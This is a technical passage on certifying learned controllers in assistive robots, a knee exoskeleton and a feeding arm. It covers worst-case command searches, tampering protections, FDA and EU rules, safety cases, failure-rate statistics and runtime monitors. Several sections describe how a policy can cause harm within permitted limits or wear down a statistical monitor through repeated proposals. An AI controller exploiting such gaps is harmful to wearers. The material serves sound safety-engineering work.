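Ordinary tests sample what the policy usually does. A more demanding test replaces the policy with a program that searches for commands that harm a simulated wearer while obeying every limit. Engineers choose a measure of harm, such as how far the body drops or the pressure under a cuff. The program generates a sequence of commands, the real envelope software corrects them, and a simulation calculates the harm. An optimiser then changes the sequence to increase the harm and repeats the process thousands of times.

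On Device A, such a search might find a gap between the limits for a free leg and those for a loaded one. During swing, the envelope allows the knee to bend. A harmful policy could keep it bent 25 degrees until the foot lands without breaking any limit, including those on torque, speed and power. If that leg then has to carry the whole body, holding the knee takes about 64 N m, but neither the policy nor the fallback can get more than 40 N m from the motor, so the wearer sinks. To prevent this, the envelope needs a new rule that requires the knee to be nearly straight before landing, with the brake ready to engage if it is not.

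The search should also vary the wearer's behaviour and the size of sensor errors, since a command may cause harm only when the wearer stumbles. For Device B, it could look for a path that stays below the speed and force limits but returns to the same sore spot on the gum at every mouthful. Engineers should replay the worst cases on a dummy, because an optimiser may exploit a mistake in the simulation. A search that finds nothing dangerous is only weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed a dangerous sequence.

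### Tampering

An attacker may also cause faults deliberately by interfering with the sensors, the instructions or the limit settings. The effects can resemble those of accidental faults, so many of the same protections apply. But an attacker can choose the worst moment and cause several faults at once, so estimates that assume random failures are too optimistic.

The protections that carry over are the different types of sensor, the outer limits that a model can only tighten, and the settings that the policy's computer cannot change. Any authorised change to a limit should also require a verified identity, a physical action at the device and a permanent record. The device should accept only software digitally signed by the manufacturer. Wireless connections should have no access to the torque loop, and the envelope should keep working if those connections fail.

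Testers can check these protections in simulation or on a dummy by supplying false readings, altered instructions and unauthorised settings. They also have to check what the device does after it detects tampering. Device A should refuse the change, keep supporting the knee and guide the wearer to a seat before it shuts down. Testers should include false security alarms in the same calculation as the monitor's other false trips.

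## Assembling the evidence for certification

Before a device can go on sale, the company may also have to use the evidence from these tests to convince people outside it. The device's stated purpose affects who those people are and what they ask for more than its hardware does. The same powered knee is a medical device if it is intended for people with paralysis, but a machine and a consumer product if it is intended for hikers.

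### One piece of hardware, several sets of rules

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Device A, for someone who cannot stand unaided | Class II medical device | Medical device, probably class IIa or IIb |
| The same knee, for healthy hikers | Consumer product, with no federal approval before sale | Machinery |
| Device B, for someone who cannot eat unaided | Medical device, possibly class I | Medical device, possibly class I |

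The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device. A powered device that treats a patient by applying energy is usually in class IIa, or in IIb if it could apply that energy in a hazardous way. Device A can apply 40 N m to a leg that may not feel pain, so its manufacturer should prepare for a dispute over whether the device belongs in IIb.

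Device B is a medical device because it compensates for a disability, but it may only be in class I, where most manufacturers assess their own products. The United States also has a class I category for medical eating aids, which need no review before sale. That category mainly describes adapted cutlery, so FDA might not accept a motorised arm in it. Device B could still face less outside review than the robot strapped to a leg, even though it reaches into a person's mouth.

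The machinery rules may not apply to research prototypes at all. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* lists machinery built for temporary research use in laboratories among the exclusions. Most of the learned exoskeleton controllers described earlier ran on research devices, so an assessor may never have reviewed their published safety measures.

### Clearance in the United States

FDA's category for powered exoskeletons covers motorised prescription devices worn over a paralysed or weakened leg, including those that act on a single joint. Device A fits this description. FDA created the category in June 2014, when it classified the first such device and attached special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of product. According to FDA (2015), every later 510(k) applicant must also meet these controls. A 510(k) application must show that a device is substantially equivalent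 to one already legally on the market.

The controls are in 21 CFR 890.3480, which FindLaw reproduces in full. The table lists the controls most directly relevant to an envelope, each with evidence that Device A's manufacturer could offer.

| Special control | Possible evidence for Device A |
|---|---|
| Software verification, validation and hazard analysis | Hazard list, proof of the trip rule, complete check of its code |
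| Mechanical bench testing, including durability | Brake and frame still work after a year's worth of strides |
| Simulated use of commands and safeguards in worst-case conditions and after durability testing | Dummy leg pushes against a worn brake with the battery low |
| Verification and validation of any manual override | A companion frees a locked knee with the power off |
| Accuracy of features and safeguards | Angle error stays under 1 degree; braking starts within 10 milliseconds |
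| Clinical testing under the proposed conditions of use | Trials with the supervision, obstacles and terrain that the label will describe |
| Training for clinician, user and companion | Each can operate every safety feature afterwards |

The requirement to test the safeguards after the durability test is sensible, because a brake that passes when new may slip once worn. At 3,000 strides a day, Device A's brake and frame go through about 1.1 million strides a year. A test rig running one stride a second would take 13 days to reproduce them.

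None of the controls sets a maximum failure rate or mentions learned controllers. A neural network counts as software, and the manufacturer has to decide what verifying it means.

*Powered Exoskeletons*, a set of slides by Saha, an FDA reviewer, lists ReWalk as the first device, cleared through the De Novo route for new kinds of product. Indego and Ekso followed through 510(k), which requires substantial equivalence to an earlier device. All three have motors at the hips and knees. Device A has no hip motor and runs on a learned policy, so its manufacturer would have to explain both differences. If they raise new kinds of safety questions, the manufacturer may be unable to show substantial equivalence and may need to file a De Novo request instead.

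FDA's database also records a decision of substantial equivalence for Cyberdyne, which makes the HAL exoskeleton. Innolitics' *K171909 · Cyberdyne, Inc* lists many groups that the decision says should not use the device, including people with no remaining motor function, pressure sores, severely limited joint range, unhealed fractures or a weight above 100 kg. Several of these exclusions match hazards on Device A's list. They reduce risk without any change to the controller, but they also limit what the clearance can establish, because evidence from people with some muscle function is of little use in judging safety for a wearer who has none.

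### Machinery law in Europe

The knee sold to hikers comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need a third-party assessment, two of which involve machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machinery that contains such systems, in which case the assessment covers only those systems.

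The wording gives designers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. Neither category seems to apply if a conventional monitor and brake protect the hiker's knee and the policy only sets how much help to give, but one of them may apply if a neural network controls when to brake. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before sale, since training produced its behaviour but it does not evolve in use. A manufacturer with a learned monitor would be wise to prepare for the stricter reading.

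Machines with AI safety components were also subject to a second law, the EU AI Act of 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, while the laws in Section B have to supply equivalent requirements themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

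The European Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, but the regulation has no harmonised standards of its own for AI. Manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act instead.

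### Medical devices under two laws

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Device A will have to comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The 2026 regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for such products to 2 August 2028. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date covers most medical devices that contain AI.

An AI component of a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs a third-party assessment. The 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, but perhaps not enough to exclude Device A's policy. The definition covers any component that performs a safety function or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The policy performs no safety function, because the purpose of such a function must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property,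 and the regulation's preamble excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, performance or convenience. But the policy's failure could endanger the wearer if it stopped supporting a loaded knee.

Planning for high-risk status is safer for the manufacturer than arguing that the policy's failure endangers nobody because the envelope catches such failures. That argument depends on how well the envelope works, and it is weakest for harm that occurs within the envelope's limits, such as harm from badly timed torque.

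To relieve some of the double burden, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit because product law already gives equal protection. It must also publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of risk and quality procedures. For now, a company designing Device A has to prepare its evidence without knowing which duties will remain.

Under certain conditions, notified bodies for medical devices may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for high-risk AI begin to apply, so a manufacturer has reason to check that its notified body plans to obtain the designation.

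A manufacturer can keep selling a model without meeting the high-risk requirements if at least one unit was lawfully on the EU market before the 2 August 2028 deadline and the design does not change significantly. Two exoskeleton models with the same design could therefore face different rules because one reached the market a month earlier. The exemption also gives manufacturers an incentive to launch early and then leave the controller unchanged, even when a safer version is available.

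### A reform that could remove the overlap

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the medical-device rules more broadly. An official evaluation had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list. The Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*).

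EU institutions had already argued over this while negotiating the 2026 regulation. According to the manufacturers' group MedTech Europe, Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into product law, but the Council, which represents national governments, kept the two sets of duties in parallel. Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the device reform to become the main place for settling the question.

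On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted on its version of the reform, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises the position the Council adopted on 8 December for lowering AI safety requirements. Neither TÜV-Verband nor MedTech Europe is neutral, because TÜV-Verband's members earn money from inspections and MedTech Europe's members save money when there are fewer of them.

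The law has not changed yet. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the institutions then have to agree on a text. Until they do, August 2028 remains the date to plan for.

### Standards for robots that touch people

Laws state what a product must achieve, and technical standards describe accepted ways to achieve it. The main standard for personal and commercial service robots is ISO 13482. The current edition dates from 2014, and its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026, according to ISO.

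The 2024 draft, whose contents list appears in ISO's *Robotics*, has a chapter on wearable robots that covers loss of power, instability, putting the device on and taking it off, harmful assistive forces, uncoordinated motion, and joint injuries when assistance exceeds the wearer's range of motion. Another part covers robots that make autonomous decisions. The draft also sets performance requirements for safety functions such as speed, force and stability control, based on how severe and how likely the harm is and whether the person could avoid it.

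This is close to Device A's own hazard list, but the standard excludes medical robots. It would apply to the hiker's knee, whose wearer can usually stand without it, but not to the version for someone who cannot stand unaided. Designers of Device A can still use it as a checklist. ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, which covers requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was listed as a working draft in April 2026, so it does not help manufacturers yet.

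IEC 80601-2-78, the rehabilitation-robot standard mentioned with the hazard list, covers Device A. It belongs to the IEC 60601 family for medical electrical equipment, and two ideas from that family suit assistive robots well.

Essential performance is a clinical function, such as holding up a loaded knee, whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Once the manufacturer has identified that function as essential, a design that cuts the motor's power in response to every fault is hard to defend.

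The other is single-fault safety. The device has to remain safe with any one fault present, and if that fault could go unnoticed, the designer also has to consider what happens when another follows it. Suppose Device A's brake fails silently once in 10,000 hours of wear, and the knee needs the brake once in 1,000 hours. If the device tests the brake at the start of each 8-hour day, a failure goes unnoticed for four hours on average. The brake is then unavailable about 0.04% of the time, and the knee collapses as a result about once in 2.5 million hours. If a technician tests the brake only once a year, it is unavailable about 13% of the time, and the knee collapses about once in 7,500 hours, or every two and a half years for one wearer. The daily test takes a few seconds and makes these collapses more than 300 times less frequent than the yearly test does.

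### Why standards favour a conventional safety function

Machinery engineers usually express reliability using ISO 13849, which grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a to PL e, the strictest. To choose the required grade, they ask whether an injury could be serious, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. A fall from Device A could cause serious injury, and the wearer is exposed to this hazard all day and can hardly avoid it. The standard's risk graph therefore gives PL e, although a designer who can justify a low probability of the hazardous event may lower it to PL d. No general rule requires a performance level for a medical device, but the scale is a useful measure of how reliable the envelope needs to be.

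To show that a safety function meets its grade, engineers assess how often its parts fail, whether a second channel can take over, how many faults the system detects, and how well it resists shared causes of failure. This works for relays, sensors and brakes, which wear out at rates that laboratories can measure. A neural network that gives a wrong command will give it again whenever it receives the same inputs, so how often it fails depends on what the wearer does rather than on the age of its parts.

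IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, treats such errors as systematic failures and controls them mainly through the development process. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design and the code, and test every part against its requirement. Device A's trip rule suits this method, but a trained network does not, because no single weight corresponds to the requirement that the knee must not buckle. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety integrity levels.

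ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, extends this thinking to AI. It classifies uses of AI by whether the AI carries out the safety function, helps engineers develop it, affects it only indirectly, or is kept from affecting it by design. The report also grades AI technologies by how well existing safety methods apply to them. Its suggested architectures include a supervisor that keeps an AI component within safe limits and a switch to a simpler backup. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

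Device A's policy is a use with an indirect effect. It does not perform the safety function, but a worse policy makes the envelope act more often. If the envelope misses one dangerous command in 1,000, a policy that issues a dangerous command every 10 hours causes a hazardous event every 10,000 hours, compared with every million hours for the better policy in the earlier example.

With the envelope in place, the manufacturer therefore has to show that dangerous commands from the policy are rare enough, not that they never occur. It also has to show that the policy cannot disable or bypass the envelope, and that the policy's behaviour within the limits is acceptable. Whether that behaviour is acceptable is a clinical question, which the manufacturer cannot answer by meeting a reliability standard.

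### A safety case for Device A

A safety case brings this evidence together. For each hazard, it contains a claim, an argument for the claim, and the evidence and assumptions behind each step. FDA guidance has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014, and the form suits any device whose safety evidence combines proofs, bench tests and trials.

Take the claim that Device A's knee will not pass the wearer's limit. The argument has four steps, and each needs different evidence:

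1. The trip rule leaves enough distance to stop. A mathematical proof supports this.
2. The code matches the rule. The complete check of all 4.8 million combinations of angle and speed supports this.
3. The hardware runs the code and starts braking within 10 milliseconds. Timing measurements and fault injection support this.
4. The wearer's muscles push with no more than 10 N m. Measurements on people like the intended wearer would support this, and they are the evidence most likely to be missing.

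A good safety case makes it clear when the fourth step is a guess, even if the first three are almost beyond dispute. The table applies the same structure to the other hazards.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main assumption | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loaded knee does not give way | The brake engages early and holds more than body weight requires | Power cuts on a weighted leg; brake tests after wear | The foot sensor detects the load | Forced fallbacks while intended users are standing up |
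| Mistimed torque does not cause a fall | Limits on opposing torque leave time to recover | Perturbed walking; search for the worst permitted commands | The wearer can recover with crutches or the other leg | Results from people with weak muscles |
| A spasm does not cause injury | Joint speed stays below the reflex threshold | Clinical measurement; simulated patients | The threshold stays the same all day | Repeated measurements as the wearer tires |
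| The cuff does not damage skin | Sensors prompt a rest before damage begins | Day-long test on an artificial leg; skin checks | The sensors cover the points of highest pressure | Recovery time of skin under changing loads |
| Standing does not break weakened bone | Screening excludes people at high risk | X-rays, bone-density scans and trial records | Bones do not weaken after screening | Long-term use at home |
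| False alarms rarely cause falls | Both needless takeovers and falls during them are rare | Device logs; fallbacks in a harness | Harness trials resemble real use | Enough forced fallbacks |

In the earlier calculation, a monitor with one false trip in 10 million decisions met its target only if no more than 1 in 1,050 fallbacks ended in a fall. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,150 forced fallbacks without a fall. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve that many in people who cannot stand unaided.

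Lowering the false-trip rate reduces the evidence needed about falls. If false trips occur only once in 100 million decisions, as many as 1 in 105 fallbacks may end in a fall, and about 315 fallbacks without a fall are enough to support that limit. Demonstrating this false-trip rate takes 300 million decisions without a false trip, which 100 devices make in about a day. Neighbouring decisions are not independent, so the real test should last much longer and include every normal activity. Even so, evidence about false trips is far easier to collect than evidence about falls.

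A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 a fire destroyed one of the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Device A's team should therefore ask someone who did not write the case to look for evidence against each claim, and record what that person finds.

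### How many hours prove a failure rate?

If a manufacturer wanted to do without an envelope, it would have to show by testing that the policy itself is safe enough. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P = e^(−λn)

The highest rate still compatible with a failure-free test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for it gives

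λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

1,000 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one per 333 hours. The table applies the formula to the upper edge of each performance level, for 100 devices used 8 hours every day.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 weeks |
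| PL b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| PL c | 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 3.4 years |
| PL d | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 years |
| PL e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 103 years |

If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and the test must run for 4.7 million hours, or 16 years, to reach the upper edge of PL d. The exoskeleton group in the veterans' trial used their devices at home for at most about 860 hours in total. Even with no failures, reaching PL d would take about 3,500 times as many hours.

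ISO 13849 does not require such a test. Its failure rates apply to the parts of a safety function, and engineers calculate them from component data. The numbers show what testing alone would have to achieve if the policy had no envelope.

Companies with large fleets can collect operating hours much faster. If the more than 20,000 exoskeletons that Hypershell has sold each ran for an hour a day, they would accumulate 3 million hours in about five months. But those hours come mostly from healthy people, who may recover from a failure without noticing or reporting it. The data would support a claim about hikers but provide very little evidence about someone whose leg cannot hold them. At one dangerous failure per million hours, that fleet would have about seven such failures a year.

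### Testing the envelope instead

An envelope splits the claim into two parts that are much easier to test. Suppose the team first shows that Device A's policy gives a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours. That takes 3,000 hours without one, or about four days with 100 devices. The team then shows that the envelope misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands. That takes 3,000 interventions without a miss, or 50 hours on a dummy leg at one a minute. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is below one in a million hours.

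The calculation slightly overstates the envelope's advantage, because each bound has 95% confidence but the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,700 hours and 3,700 interventions, which is still about a thousandth of the direct test. This reduction in testing is the strongest practical reason to build a verified envelope.

Sceptics can object that this only shifts the difficulty to two assumptions, neither of which is supported by the proof of the trip rule. The first is that the 3,000 interventions on the dummy resemble the dangerous moments that real wearers meet, even though the dummy resists exactly as hard as its designers chose. The second is that the two failures are independent, which would not hold if a shared sensor were faulty.

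Suppose a wearer has one spasm a year that exceeds the 10 N m allowance, and 1% of such spasms happen while the knee is moving fast towards its limit. Even if the policy, the monitor and the brake all work perfectly, the guarantee then fails about once in 292,000 hours, more than three times as often as PL d allows.

Hardly anyone has measured these quantities in the people who would depend on the device, so the objection is right about current evidence. But it is still easier to gather evidence for the envelope than for the policy, because a team can measure spasms directly, without waiting for an injury. To show that spasms above 10 N m occur less than once in 10,000 hours, the team needs 30,000 hours of recordings without a spasm that strong, which 100 wearers would provide in about five weeks. If only 1% of spasms come at a dangerous moment, the rate of dangerous spasms is just within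 PL d. A bare policy has no comparable shortcut, because nobody can list in advance the situations in which it will fail.

Total recorded hours can also obscure differences between wearers. If none of 100 wearers has a strong spasm during the recordings, up to 3% of all wearers could still be prone to them, and the average rate would understate their risk. The safety case should therefore require a clinician to measure each wearer at fitting and set the spasm allowance for that leg.

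## Keeping the envelope valid when the policy changes

A safety case covers the device that the team tested, but the policy in that device will change. It may adapt to one wearer during use, or the manufacturer may release a retrained version or offer the device for a new task or group of users. Repeating every test after each change would make improvements very expensive, but without any new tests the safety case would cover a controller that is no longer in use. The team therefore has to know which evidence depended on the policy.

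### Evidence that never depended on the policy

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety guarantee survives any replacement of the policy. They prove that

chance of breaking a safety rule ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the device's true state ever falls outside the range of possible states the monitor computes. ε is the chance, in one cycle, that the check allows commands it should reject, and Σ adds these chances over all cycles. If the check is a fixed formula, such as Device A's trip rule, ε is zero. η is the chance that the design-time argument fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as proved. None of these terms refers to the policy, so the bound holds even if the policy is replaced by a hostile one halfway through.

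The proof requires that the state estimate, the check and the fallback stay unchanged, and that the policy has no other route to the motor. Γ and η must also hold whatever the policy does, which is hard to establish. If engineers measured Device A's one-degree angle error during gentle walking under the old policy, a policy that moves the wearer faster may shift the cuff further. It may also stretch muscles faster and provoke more spasms above the 10 N m allowance. Recordings of spasms therefore remain valid after an update only if the envelope's speed limit keeps every policy below the wearer's reflex threshold.

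A policy update can also weaken a monitor without changing the monitor's code. Suppose the monitor uses a statistical test that wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, and the new policy proposes another command after each rejection. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the monitor has a 40% chance of accepting one within ten tries and a 92% chance within fifty. Device A's trip rule avoids this problem because it calculates the allowed commands from the knee's state and rejects a disallowed command however often the policy proposes it.

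Wan and colleagues treat the frequency of fallbacks as a matter of performance, not safety, but on Device A it also affects safety. In the earlier calculation, one needless takeover every 35 days met the target of one fall in ten years if 1 in 105 takeovers ended in a fall. At that rate, an update that raised takeovers to one a day would cause a fall every 105 days on average, even though the proof of the trip rule would still be valid.

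### What each change leaves standing

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to one wearer | Proof of the trip rule, check of its code, brake and timing tests | Comfort, intervention rate and recovery from missed help, for that wearer |
| Retrained policy | The same, plus the search for the worst permitted commands | Rate of dangerous commands, mistimed torque, intervention rate, comfort, how wearers adapt |
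| New task or user group | The form of the proof, and hardware tests that cover the new loads | Hazard list, limits, muscle allowance, safe states and all human trials |

Adaptation during use is the hardest of these to test beforehand, because the final controller does not exist yet. Rushby describes the same difficulty in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* for aircraft that adapt to damage. Engineers cannot verify stability against a model the aircraft learns in flight. Certification still needs assumptions about the damage, and useful ones are almost impossible to state. Device A's manufacturer can restrict the adaptation instead. If the policy may only scale its assistance between 50% and 100% and shift its timing by up to 50 milliseconds, the team can test the extremes of that range and several points inside it.

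The team has to repeat the 3,000-hour test for dangerous commands whenever the policy is retrained. The new policy can first run in the background, calculating commands while the old one controls the knee. This shows which commands the envelope would reject, but not how wearers respond to the new assistance. Wearers who have learned to rely on one pattern of assistance may stumble when it changes, so their first walk with the update should be in a harness. When a language model rewrites a control program between trials, each revision needs the same tests and precautions.

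The search for the worst permitted commands is still valid after retraining because it didn't use the policy. The 3,000 test interventions on a dummy leg are still valid only if engineers chose them to cover the whole range of dangerous commands. If the engineers based them on the old policy's mistakes instead, the new policy may make mistakes that the envelope handles less well.

A new task can defeat a monitor that worked perfectly for the old one. Suppose Device A originally helped only with standing and walking, so its monitor could treat any fast bending under load as a collapse. If the company adds help with sitting down, the same motion may be deliberate. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for such cases:

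α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of allowing the motion when it is a collapse, β is the chance of blocking it when it is deliberate, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two, from 0 to 1. If the readings are identical for both, δ is 0, and a monitor that allows only 1% of collapses must block at least 99% of attempts to sit. With δ at 0.5, it must still block at least 49%. Retraining the policy cannot lower these minimums. Device A would need another source of information, such as a seat sensor or a button that the wearer presses before sitting.

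### Planned changes in the United States

An exoskeleton clearance letter from FDA refers the manufacturer to guidance on when a change needs a new 510(k) application. If the manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in the device's marketing submission, FDA reviews them together, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects.

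| Part of the plan | What Device A's plan could contain |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on more walking data, with the same sensors, limits, monitor, brake and intended wearers |
| Methods | Fixed tests and pass marks, 3,000 hours in the background, harness trials, release to ten wearers first |
| Effects | More takeovers could cause falls; wearers may need practice with the new timing |

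The envelope makes such a plan easier to write, because the manufacturer can promise that a large part of the safety evidence will not change. Adding a new user group does not fit well in a plan, because the manufacturer has to review the hazard list again.

Exoskeleton makers do not seem to have adopted these plans widely. FDA's record for the Atalante X, cleared in October 2025, lists no authorised plan. FDA's records for the EksoNR (2020) and two earlier Ekso models (2016) list none either, but both predate the final guidance on AI-enabled devices, which Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) dates to December 2024. These three records do not rule out a plan for another exoskeleton or assistive robot.

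### Substantial modification in Europe

The knee sold to hikers comes under the EU's machinery rules instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the product is on the market, that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
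- It requires either new guards or protective devices that mean altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

A retrained policy that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, although the knee must still meet the regulation's safety requirements. The definition matters more when someone else changes the policy. Suppose a rental company installs a more aggressive policy. If the original envelope still controls the risk, the company needs no new protective device and has probably not made a substantial modification. If it has to add a sensor and rewrite the monitor, it probably has. The company then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for that knee, including a new conformity assessment. A hiker who makes the same change to their own knee does not take on those duties. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors,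 who become manufacturers if their change might affect compliance.

The regulation requires third-party assessment for machine-learning safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term. Read narrowly, it covers only systems that keep learning in use. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it also covers networks frozen after training, because their behaviour still emerged from learning and can be just as hard to predict.

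The broad reading treats every trained network as self-evolving, which makes the phrase redundant because the same categories already include the words "machine learning". Intertek also has a commercial interest in wider coverage because it sells AI assurance services. But the narrow reading leaves the categories nearly empty, since few manufacturers would let a safety function rewrite itself in use.

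Official guidance has not settled the dispute. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the official guide in November 2026, none of them about AI. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The guide will be non-binding even when finished, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Until the dispute is settled, a manufacturer with a learned monitor could face the question again at every update.

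### Policies that have to behave oddly in order to adapt

Some policies adapt based on how the machine responds to their commands. After a sudden change, such as a slipped cuff, the first few commands may be wrong, and a strict monitor may take over before the policy has adapted enough to recover.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) found that a safety shield that switched to a safe mode and stayed there could suppress a controller capable of recovering from faults. In a simulated spacecraft, that controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength, while a conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none. Device A's rule of keeping the fallback active after three trips in a minute could suppress a capable controller in the same way.

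Shojaei's remedy is a recovery-deadline certificate, a statistical bound on how long a successful recovery should take. The shield can wait that long, then intervene if the controller hasn't recovered. With the certificate, the controller was 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failed recoveries.

The bound comes from split conformal prediction, which uses a set of calibration trials kept separate from training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule. Sort the n results from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable miss rate α, and take the result at position

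k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose Device A's team slips the cuff on each of 19 volunteers and times the policy's recovery in seconds:

0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.39, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.80

For a 10% miss rate, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the deadline is 0.55 seconds. For 5%, k is 19 and the deadline is 0.80 seconds. For 1%, k is 20, but there are only 19 results, so the method gives no finite deadline. A finite deadline at 1% would require at least 99 trials.

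The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true percentage for a single set, which here is Beta(18, 2). About one in twelve 19-trial sets would produce a deadline that fewer than 80% of future recoveries meet. With 199 trials, the percentage that meet the deadline would usually be within about 4 percentage points of 90%.

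The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new recovery was equally likely to appear anywhere among the calibration trials. This assumption fails if the volunteers were healthy and the wearer is not. If a wearer's recoveries take 50% longer, only 14 of the 19 calibration times (74%) would still meet the 0.55-second deadline. With five adaptations a day, the fallback would interrupt a recovery more than once a day instead of once every two days. Repeated recoveries by one tiring wearer are not exchangeable either, and *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls the assumption a strong one for time series. A new policy needs new trials because the old times were measured under the old policy.

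More data does not necessarily help with unfamiliar conditions. The spacecraft controller's recovery rate dropped to between 57% and 67% for faults outside the range used in training, and adding four times as much data from inside that range lowered the rate further.

A deadline that holds 90% of the time cannot by itself protect a knee, so it should delay only trips triggered by unusual behaviour. The joint-limit trip rule and the minimum support for a loaded leg stay in force during the delay. If the policy is about to leave the recoverable set after 0.1 seconds, the fallback takes over at that point. A freely falling body drops 10 cm in about a quarter of 0.55 seconds, so a loaded knee gets no grace period.

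A proved limit on recovery time can sometimes replace a statistical one. In a simulation in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), an adaptive controller returned to the safe region in 0.528 seconds, and the proved limit was 2.324 seconds. The proof needs no calibration group but does require a model of the system. A deadline set at the proved limit would also be slow to catch a real failure, because it is more than four times the actual recovery time. A simpler controller in the same simulation re-entered the safe region after 0.707 seconds and then left it again, so Device A should count a recovery only when the knee's motion stays normal.

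### What to record in use

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Interventions per 100 strides, stand-ups and sit-downs, counted separately | A problem with one task that the total hides |
| Time spent near a limit, measured by a second sensor | A policy that relies on the envelope to stop it |
| Each fallback, with its cause, the wearer's posture and the outcome | How often fallbacks end in falls outside the laboratory |
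| Complaints, with the software version | Mistimed help, sore skin and other harm within the limits |

The intervention rate may fall because the policy has improved or because the monitor is missing unsafe states. If Device A's angle sensor drifts until it shows the knee 5 degrees further from its limit than it is, the monitor trips less often while the danger grows. Time near the limit also appears to fall if the same sensor measures it, so the log should include data from a second sensor. Wearers can also lower the rate by avoiding a task in which the device has jerked them.

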